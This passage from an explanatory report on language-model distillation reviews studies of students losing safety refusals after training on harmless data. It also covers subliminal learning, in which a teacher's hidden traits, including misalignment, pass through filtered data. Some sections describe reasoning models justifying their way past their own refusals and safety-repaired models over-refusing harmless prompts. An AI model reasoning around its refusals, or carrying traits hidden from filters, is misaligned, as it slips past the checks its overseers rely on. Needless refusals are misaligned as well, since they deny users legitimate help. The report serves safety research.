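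MOPD can also give too little weight to subjects with short answers. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that when the loss is summed over all tokens, each subject's influence depends on how many tokens its answers contain rather than how many prompts it has. A 50-token refusal would then count 1/200 as much as a 10,000-token math solution. Ma and colleagues divide each answer's loss by its length, which should prevent this. Prompt routing is another weakness. Most implementations choose the teacher by a fixed subject label, according to *MOPD-Router* (2026). A harmful request labeled as programming would go to the programming teacher, even if only another teacher had been trained on when to refuse.

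### The same model as its own teacher

A developer with no better model to learn from can use the student itself as the teacher. For Composer 2.5, Cursor did this by giving the teacher a hint, and the loss has the same form as before:

$$L_{\text{self}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, h, a_{<t})\big)$$

The hint is $h$, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. For example, if a coding model keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the real tools. If the model makes the same mistake even with the hint, the two sets of predictions barely differ and there is little to learn.

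An earlier version of the model can also be the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model learned some of the facts but became worse at following instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
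|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% version after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. SFT may be less suited to this kind of repair. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, its instruction-following score fell. The lab suggests that each small batch differs by chance from the model's true probabilities. Training on it shifts the model slightly, and the old answers then no longer match what the model would write. In on-policy distillation, the student writes new answers after each update and the teacher stays fixed, so these errors don't build up.

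### When the tokenizers differ

Losses that compare the teacher's and student's probabilities assume that both models divide text into the same tokens. If the teacher treats "password" as one token and the student splits it into "pass" and "word", the teacher's probability for the whole word doesn't correspond to the student's probability for "pass", and every later token is at a different position in the two sequences.

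When the student and teacher split text into different tokens, sequence alignment finds the points where both models have reached the same character and compares the probabilities they give the text in between. If the student gives "pass" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "word" 0.8, its probability for "password" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The software can compare this with the teacher's single probability for "password", which is enough to score the words the student actually wrote.

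Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next word is harder when their tokenizers differ. Vocabulary alignment pairs tokens spelled the same in both vocabularies, but some tokens have no match. Optimal transport doesn't need exact pairs, because it measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) lists these methods along with newer ones that align smaller units of text. In that paper, Shang, Zhang and colleagues used cross-tokenizer distillation to train two Llama models with a smaller teacher from another family. A different tokenizer therefore no longer rules out on-policy training, though it adds approximations that a teacher from the student's own family avoids.

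### Costs and gains

The most widely cited figure for training compute comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Alibaba started with an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on teachers' text, then trained it further in two ways, using only math and programming prompts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not reported |
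| With RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than RL with a tenth of the GPU hours. It also increased the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 tries, from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left it unchanged. That seems to conflict with the finding that reverse KL reduces variety, but Alibaba doesn't specify which direction of KL it used. The comparison excludes the GPU hours used to train the teacher.

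Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with more SFT. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which brought the model's AIME 2024 score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%, and would have used 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the examples already existed and 30 times as much if a teacher had to write them.

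Those ratios are extrapolated, because nobody ran the SFT to 2 million examples. They also count only the compute used to go from 60% to 70%. Including the initial fine-tuning, which both routes need, lowers the ratios to about 3.4 with existing examples and 4.4 with new ones. The saving is still large, but Thinking Machines Lab has an interest in the result because it ran the experiments on Tinker, its own training service. The on-policy method's advantage may be larger in GPU time, since a teacher can score many tokens at once. However, the student's writing is the slow part, and *DistillLens* (2026) found that on-policy methods usually train more slowly than methods that use stored text.

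Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, and the lab reports that this took 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. It explains that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, which a student learning from the finished model can skip. The reduction applies only to copying the skill, since the RL run had to come first.

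## How students lose refusals when trained on harmless data

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to models that others distill from Claude without permission. It also says these models can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges "contain little about those subjects". Anthropic gives no measurements for either claim.

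Claude's filters and account checks run outside the model, so a student trained on its outputs does not inherit them. Whether the student learns Claude's refusals is an empirical question. A company that mostly asks Claude for code and step-by-step reasoning will collect few refusals. If the student started as a finished chat model, it also has refusals of its own, and further training can weaken them even when every example is harmless.

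The second claim needs evidence throughout. Anthropic plausibly argues that better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. Hinton and colleagues trained a student that recognized 3s without seeing any in training, but it learned from soft labels, while people distilling Claude get only its text.

### Three students and 11,435 harmless examples

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured how much of its own refusal behavior a student keeps after distillation. The three students were small chat models that already refused most harmful requests, so any increase in attack success rate (ASR) is a loss of refusal behavior. Each learned from a larger model in its own family: a 3-billion-parameter Llama from an 8-billion one, a 2-billion Gemma from a 9-billion one, and a 3-billion Qwen from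 a 7-billion one.

The training examples came from Dolly, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. One example is a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss gave equal weight to reproducing Dolly's answer and to matching the teacher's probabilities, using forward KL. The student was trained with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights and takes less compute than training all the weights.

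The researchers trained each student in two formats, a chat template and plain text. The chat template surrounds every message with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The plain format uses only ordinary text, with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". They also fine-tuned each student on Dolly's answers, without a teacher. They tested all the students in the chat format, which most users would encounter, on four sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The table gives the ASR in percent on the two broadest sets.

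| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat | SFT only, plain | SFT only, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 17.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 41.7 |
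| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

After distillation in the chat format, all three students were less safe on all four tests. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench more than tripled. The increases on AdvBench and JailbreakBench were smaller, between 1.5 and 8.3 points. The plain format did much less damage to Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's ASR on HarmBench still more than doubled.

Students trained without a teacher lost nearly as many refusals. Averaged over the six rows, chat-format distillation raised the ASR by 15.5 points and chat-format SFT raised it by 11.8. Most of that difference comes from Llama's result on HarmBench, which looks unusual. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled the same model with reverse KL, its ASR was 26.6% in the chat format and 12.6% in the plain one, close to its results with SFT. In this experiment, most of the increase in ASR came from further training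 on harmless data, and the teacher added little consistent harm.

Several of the published SFT figures for AdvBench and JailbreakBench look like fractions in a column of percentages. Llama's 0.07 on JailbreakBench, for example, is probably 7%, almost the same as the 7.25% it started with. The paper also gives two different figures for Gemma's plain-format SFT result on SORRY-Bench, 28.71 in one table and 17.80 in another. This report uses 17.80 because 28.71 is also Llama's chat-format result and may be a copying error.

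### When teacher and student share a format

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different formats, to find out which of the two caused the loss.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8 | 51.4 |

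The large losses appear only when the two formats match, including, for Llama, when both are plain. When only the student used the chat format, the attack success rate rose by just 1.3 points for Llama and 2.3 for Gemma. The researchers also point out this pattern, and it fits their numbers better than their main conclusion, that the student's format is the main cause.

The result for Gemma is hard to explain. Even when the teacher used the plain format, half of the loss still trained the student on Dolly's answers in the chat format. That training alone had brought the student's ASR to 53.2%, but with the mismatched teacher it stayed at 18.3%. Perhaps the two halves of the loss conflicted and the student changed very little. The researchers report only safety scores for the mismatched students, so it isn't clear whether those students learned anything useful.

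The teachers may also have been less safe than they seem. Budathoki and colleagues describe them as ordinary chat models in one place and as fine-tuned models in another. Chat-format fine-tuning raised the larger Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the fine-tuned version taught the student, the student was partly copying a teacher that had lost many of its refusals.

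### A medical student

Jahan and Sun (2025) report a worse failure in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had given to harmless medical questions. They then sent 50 harmful medical requests to this student model, Meditron and the original Llama. An automated judge marked 86% of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 66% of Meditron's and 46% of the original Llama's. On 5,000 more requests written by another model, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%.

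The student was less safe than the model it started from in both tests, so the training reduced its safety as well as failing to pass on Meditron's caution. This doesn't prove that the student lost refusals, because the original Llama had few to lose. Jahan and Sun call it a base model, and it attempted a real answer to 78% of the 50 requests. The original Llama's lower ASR may partly reflect poor answers rather than caution.

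Meditron was also a poor example of a safe teacher. It gave a real answer to only 14% of the requests, yet the judge marked 66% of its responses as unsafe, which is hard to reconcile. It is unclear how much the student learned from Meditron, because on one measure of similarity, the original Llama's answers to harmless questions were closer to Meditron's than the student's were. Jahan and Sun had no control student trained on medical answers from another source, so their results can't separate Meditron's influence from the effect of medical fine-tuning in general.

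### DeepSeek's students and the models they came from

The R1-Distill models are the most widely tested students, but many of the tests compare them with models they weren't built from. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built its 70-billion-parameter Llama student from a finished chat model, but its 14-billion and 32-billion Qwen students from base models. The two Qwen students never had the refusals of Qwen's chat models, so comparing them with those chat models can't show that they lost refusals in training.

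The Llama student therefore gives the clearest evidence. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Llama 3.3, the model it was trained from. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each model handled safely, so higher is better.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break company or government rules | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
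| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four tests, and much less safe with the code tool. Yet it refused more of the harmless prompts, 5% compared with Llama's 3%. R1 was also less safe than Llama 3.3 on every test, so the student may have copied some of its teacher's tendency to help with harmful requests, as well as losing refusals of its own. The unfinished version of R1 that wrote most of the training data may have been even less cautious.

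Zhou and colleagues also found that when the student and Llama both answered a harmful request, two scoring models generally rated the student's answer as more helpful to the person asking. In the phishing test, the student averaged 1.96 for manipulation skill on a scale from 0 to 5, and Llama averaged 1.61. These results give Anthropic's second claim some support, because 92% of the tokens in DeepSeek's training set were math or code.

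Results in Chinese were better. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared all six students with chat models from the same families. Four students gave a lower share of harmful answers to risky questions than the chat models did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student's share was 3.5%, compared with 6.9% for its chat model, and it refused slightly more often. The share was higher for the 14-billion and 32-billion Qwen students, which had started from base models. All six students were worse than the chat models at recognizing discrimination in multiple-choice questions. The 7-billion student scored 36%, compared with 62% for its chat model.

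Li and colleagues found a far larger loss in the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. When they added text urging the model to comply, its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for the chat model. However, they identify that chat model as Llama 3.1, while Zhou and Zhang both say the student started from Llama 3.3. They also count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe, which gives a reasoning model two chances to fail. Distillation from R1 doesn't always make a model less safe. A later DeepSeek student, built on Qwen3-8B and trained with an updated R1, had an ASR of 9.0% on SORRY-Bench under similar pressure, compared with 16.1% for Qwen3-8B itself.

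The effect also differs between safety properties. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared several reasoning models with chat models. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the distilled students scored 20% for safety and the chat models 80%. Stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, and refusals of harmless moral questions rose from 0.5% to 32.0%. But toxicity barely changed, and the students protected personal data better. When the prompt included examples that encouraged leaks, the students leaked data 50% of the time and the chat models 97%.

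A second group, which the researchers label SFT, did worse on several of these measures. Its average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9%, and it leaked personal data 83% of the time even when the prompt showed examples of refusing. The difference between the groups is weak evidence about the effects of distillation itself, because DeepSeek also trained R1-Distill with SFT alone. The starting models are also uncertain. In part of their analysis, Kini and colleagues compare the smallest R1-Distill model with a general Qwen chat model, while Zhang and colleagues name a math version of Qwen as the R1-Distill model's predecessor.

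### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. Suppose a chat model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time, and nearly always helps if it opens any other way. Almost none of the answers in thousands of harmless training examples begin with "Sorry". If training on these examples lowers that 98% to 80%, the model will help with about 20% of harmful requests instead of about 2%, even though it can still tell which requests are harmful.

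There is good evidence that the opening of a response affects whether a model refuses. Across 32 models, Li and colleagues found that supplying the start of the model's answer raised the attack success rate by 35 to 41 percentage points on average, while adding similar text to the user's prompt raised it by only 3 to 5. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning decided whether the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model refused. Even opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that the distilled model may have learned the form of careful reasoning without all of its function. These results show that refusals are easily disrupted at the start of a response, but not that training on harmless data weakens them there.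 To test that, researchers would need to measure how the opening words change during training.

Another explanation concerns the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that represent a prompt as the model reads it. Researchers can average these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is called the refusal direction because changing the model's state along it can make the model refuse more or less often.

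Budathoki and colleagues measured how similar this direction was before and after distillation, where 1 means it did not move. After chat-format distillation, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. After plain-format distillation, it was at least 0.97 for all three. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction also halved in the chat-format Gemma. The pattern doesn't fit Llama well. In the chat format, Llama's direction moved the least of the three, yet it had the largest loss on HarmBench. In the plain format, its ASR more than doubled even though the direction hardly moved.

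The researchers then removed or added the direction and tested the students on 40 harmful prompts. Removing it from the chat-format students raised the ASR from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's ASR fell, but mainly because many of its answers became repetitive or went off topic. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students lowered the ASR for all three. So the direction does affect refusal, but the plain-format students had already kept most of their refusals on most tests. It would be more informative to restore the direction in the chat-format students and see whether their refusals came back.

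Researchers also describe the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that mixing a few old safety examples into the new training prevents most of the loss, as this account would predict. But a method that protects the weights it identifies as most important for safety worked badly. With this method, the attack success rate was still 44.8% after training on math problems. Either the method picked the wrong weights, or refusals don't depend on a fixed set of them.

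Reasoning models can notice that a request is harmful and still reason their way to answering it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), models trained on long math solutions began their reasoning about harmful requests with warnings, then found a justification, such as an educational purpose, and gave the harmful details with caveats. The paper suggests that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusal as one. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the same behavior and attributes it both to the training making models more compliant in general and to the models coming to treat the request as less harmful while they reason.

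A simpler warning sign would be how far a student's answers have moved from the original model's. Kini and colleagues measured this with KL divergence and found that the models that moved furthest tended to have the worst safety results, but the measure is a rough guide at best. On prompts designed to produce toxic text, a distilled student and one trained with RL had moved almost equally far (KL of about 357 and 346), yet average toxicity rose by less than 3 points for the distilled group and by nearly 14 for the RL group.

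### Distillation or any further training

The problem predates the current wave of distillation. Alssum and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2023) with showing that fine-tuning a safe chat model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. In their own experiments, they gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 grade-school math problems. Its average attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests was then 66.0%. When they fine-tuned it to label 5,000 movie reviews as positive or negative instead, the ASR was only 6.2%. Neither run used a stronger teacher, so ordinary fine-tuning can cause a severe loss of refusals, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the task.

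Distillation can still make the loss of refusals worse through the kind of text it supplies. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* compared training on 20,000 math examples that included long reasoning with training on 20,000 that didn't. Long reasoning raised the attack success rate substantially in all three models tested, and the shorter examples did much less damage. Developers usually get long reasoning from a teacher model, because few people write out 10,000 tokens of working for a math problem. This could help explain why the OpenThoughts3 student was so much less safe than the model it started from.

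The effect of the teacher's own caution is harder to isolate, even when nobody has deliberately altered the teacher. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would train copies of one chat model on the same harmless prompts, with answers from a cautious teacher, a less cautious one and people. In the closest comparison, by Budathoki and colleagues, the teacher made little consistent difference. A cautious teacher might not be enough to keep a student safe, since *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that even students trained on refusals became less safe.

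### Cheap ways to limit the damage

Budathoki and colleagues suggest the easiest safeguard, which is to train in the plain format and let users chat in the usual one. But this loses most of the benefit of training. They measured usefulness by how closely answers overlapped with reference answers. Gemma scored 22.4 before distillation, 30.2 after chat-format distillation and 23.6 after plain-format distillation. The scores partly depend on how much the answers sound like Dolly, so they may exaggerate the difference.

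The protection also depends on which format people use. When the researchers tested the plain-format students in the plain format, those students had lost refusals too. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% to 41.0%, and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. A company that runs the model itself can enforce the chat format, but anyone who downloads the weights can use another.

With half of the examples in each format, Gemma kept nearly all the gain in usefulness, scoring 29.6, and its ASR on SORRY-Bench was 38.9% instead of 51.4%. Changing the loss to reverse KL in the chat format lowered the ASR about as much, to 41.3%, without reducing usefulness, which was 30.6. Both ASRs are still far above the 16.0% Gemma started with.

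Alssum and colleagues got much better results using methods from continual learning, which studies how to train a model on one task after another without losing earlier skills. The table shows four of these methods. The scores are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Method | ASR after math | Math score | ASR after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
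| Replay safety examples and match the original model's outputs (DER) | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Correct updates that conflict with safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Keep the model's internal state close to the original (LwF) | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Protect weights that matter for safety (EWC) | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER is a kind of distillation. Before fine-tuning, the developer saves a few safety prompts along with the safe model's scores for each possible token. During fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce those scores while it learns the new task, so its earlier version acts as its teacher for refusals. For the math task, 250 safety examples, or 5% of the training set, were enough. A-GEM uses similar examples to check whether each update would make the model worse on them and, if so, removes the part of the update that conflicts. LwF needs no safety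 examples.

These methods lower scores on the new task by a few points, and some also make the model refuse too much. When Alssum and colleagues trained models on a math task with data that was one-tenth harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF therefore looks attractive for data that a developer trusts, but it is risky otherwise, because its ASR jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful, while DER's stayed at 3.5%. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and at most 10,000 new examples, so a developer with a set as large as R1's 800,000 examples can't assume that the same small amount of replay will be enough.

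Repairing a student with extra safety training can make it refuse many harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model that had received such training. Both handled every harmful request safely when it appeared in one piece, but were less reliable when they had to work out the request from scattered fragments. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% before the extra training.

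## Teacher faults that pass through filtered data

A student can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests by training on harmless examples from almost any source, including people. It can also pick up faults specific to its teacher, even when the data passes filtering. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

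Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in a 2025 preprint. *Nature* published the finished paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. Its authors include researchers from Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI, according to Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

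In the best-known experiment, the teacher is a chat model with hidden instructions to love owls. Researchers give it lists of random numbers and ask it to continue them. They discard any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they ask this student for its favorite animal, it names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from the model without those instructions.

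Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, of which 10,000 became training data. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested politicians instead of animals. In one case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the lists of a teacher with a preference from those of the control teacher, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

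The effect varied with the animal, the model and the type of data. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral. Chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than numbers. One-digit numbers had a stronger effect than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected a weaker one because one-digit numbers give the teacher fewer options.

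Training on the numbers also changed more than the preference. Qwen's share of normal answers to the animal questions fell from about 99% to about 50%, and many of the rest mentioned the preference in an odd format. The original model declined to name a favorite politician 20% to 25% of the time, which is a mild form of refusal, and the student declined less often.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still produced harmful outputs, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能* (2026). This result matters most for safety, but there is less evidence for it. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced only the preference experiments. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tried to pass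 on misalignment in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters but could not do it reliably.

Nature Asia reports two limits that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1, and traits such as a favorite animal or tree are very simple.

### A theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting model matters. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core more simply in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which compares ordinary and quantum neural networks.

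Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, $\Delta\theta_T$. This changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A student that learns to match the teacher's outputs, using squared error as its loss, takes this first step:

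$$\delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\Delta\theta_T^{\top}\, \delta\theta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\, \Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's own change was one step of size $\varepsilon$ that reduced some loss $L_T$, then $\Delta\theta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, and the student's step changes the same loss by about

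$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^{\top}\, \delta\theta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J\, \Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student therefore gets better, or at least no worse, at whatever the teacher trained on, even if the student's own inputs are unrelated to it.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training raises them by 0.1 and 0.2. The student is trained on one output, equal to three times the first weight plus the second. The teacher's training raises this output by 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student raises its weights by 0.15 and 0.05, so both move in the same direction as the teacher's but by different amounts. If the output were instead twice the first weight minus the second, the teacher's training would not change it (2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0), and the student would learn nothing about the trait.

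The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, that both change only slightly, and that the student is trained to match the teacher's numerical outputs. SFT on text instead uses sampled words, which approximate those outputs only on average, and filtering makes the sample less representative. The theorem also covers only a single training step, while real training takes thousands.

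### What happens over many steps

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, but it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs carry information because they share the network's inner layers with the digit outputs and change only as those layers learn about digits.

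On 78% of training steps, the student's update also pointed slightly toward recognizing digits. The overlap averaged only 0.008 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognized only 10% of the digits. In this network, the small overlaps added up over many steps and caused nearly all of the transfer.

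Results from such networks don't show how large the effect will be elsewhere. Zhang and Chen found that the student's performance rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared start. They also planted a fault in how a teacher classified clothes, then trained the student only on the teacher's ordinary outputs for digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the fault, while two convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none.

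### What a language model learns from the numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behavior in a particular way. Blank and colleagues compared a model's average internal state with and without instructions to love cats, and treated the difference as the teacher's vector. They found that training a student on numbers the teacher generated gave the student a similar vector.

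They then tested whether this vector caused the transfer. It explained much of the effect, but not all of it. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instructions, the teacher's numbers passed on little of the preference. When they removed the instructions and added only the vector, the numbers did pass it on. In the student, undoing the change along its learned vector removed more than half of the preference.

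This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. In tests with 16 animals, the student usually learned a preference only if adding the teacher's vector directly to the original model also produced that preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers changed Qwen's stated preference.

The teacher and student need to share a starting model because of the vector's side effects. A vector for "cats" makes a model mention cats, and a filter can remove those mentions. But the vector also slightly changes how the model continues a list of numbers, in ways specific to that model's weights. A student with the same weights can reproduce those changes by learning the vector, but in a different model the same changes probably correspond to something else. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion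 by treating the teacher as roughly a random network, whose outputs only a student with the same network can trace back to the original bias.

How the student is trained may matter too. Blank and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA and with optimizers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight separately. Training all the weights did not raise the preference in any of the three models tested. Developers who train all of a student's weights may therefore face less risk than these experiments suggest, although some of the vector still reached those students.

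### When the teacher is a different model

A hidden preference usually doesn't pass through numbers to a student with a different base model, but it can pass through ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a deliberately biased teacher could pass a preference to students from other model families through its everyday answers, even after filters had removed every mention of the preference's subject. They suspect that different models learn some of the same associations between wording and subjects during pretraining.

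This is probably a different mechanism from the one in the theorem, because an everyday answer can hint at its writer's attitudes through choice of words or examples, while numbers have no obvious connection with owls. The result is still inconvenient for developers, since changing the base model reduces one kind of risk but not the other.

### How much of a teacher's lost refusals passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a safety fault passes from teacher to student. They made teachers that refused fewer harmful requests, had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students built from the same chat model as the teachers on the answers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then sent 100 harmful requests to every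 model.

They define the transfer ratio, $\tau$, as the student's extra attack success rate (ASR) divided by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{weakened teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original teacher}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's loss reached the student, and a ratio of 1 means all of it did. For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

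| How much the teacher was weakened | Llama 2 teacher's ASR | Llama 2 student's ASR | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher's ASR | Qwen2.5 student's ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (control) | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 6 | |
| Mildly | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderately | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strongly | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Most strongly | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

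The table leaves out the weakest setting, where the teachers hardly changed and the ratio is mostly noise. The control students' ASRs rose by only one or two points, so the ordinary loss of refusals from further training explains very little here.

Llama's student stayed almost as safe as the control until its teacher was answering nearly every harmful request, but Qwen's student was already less safe when its teacher answered 23% of them. A developer who knows only that a teacher is somewhat unsafe can't predict how much of its unsafe behavior the student will pick up without testing that pair of models.

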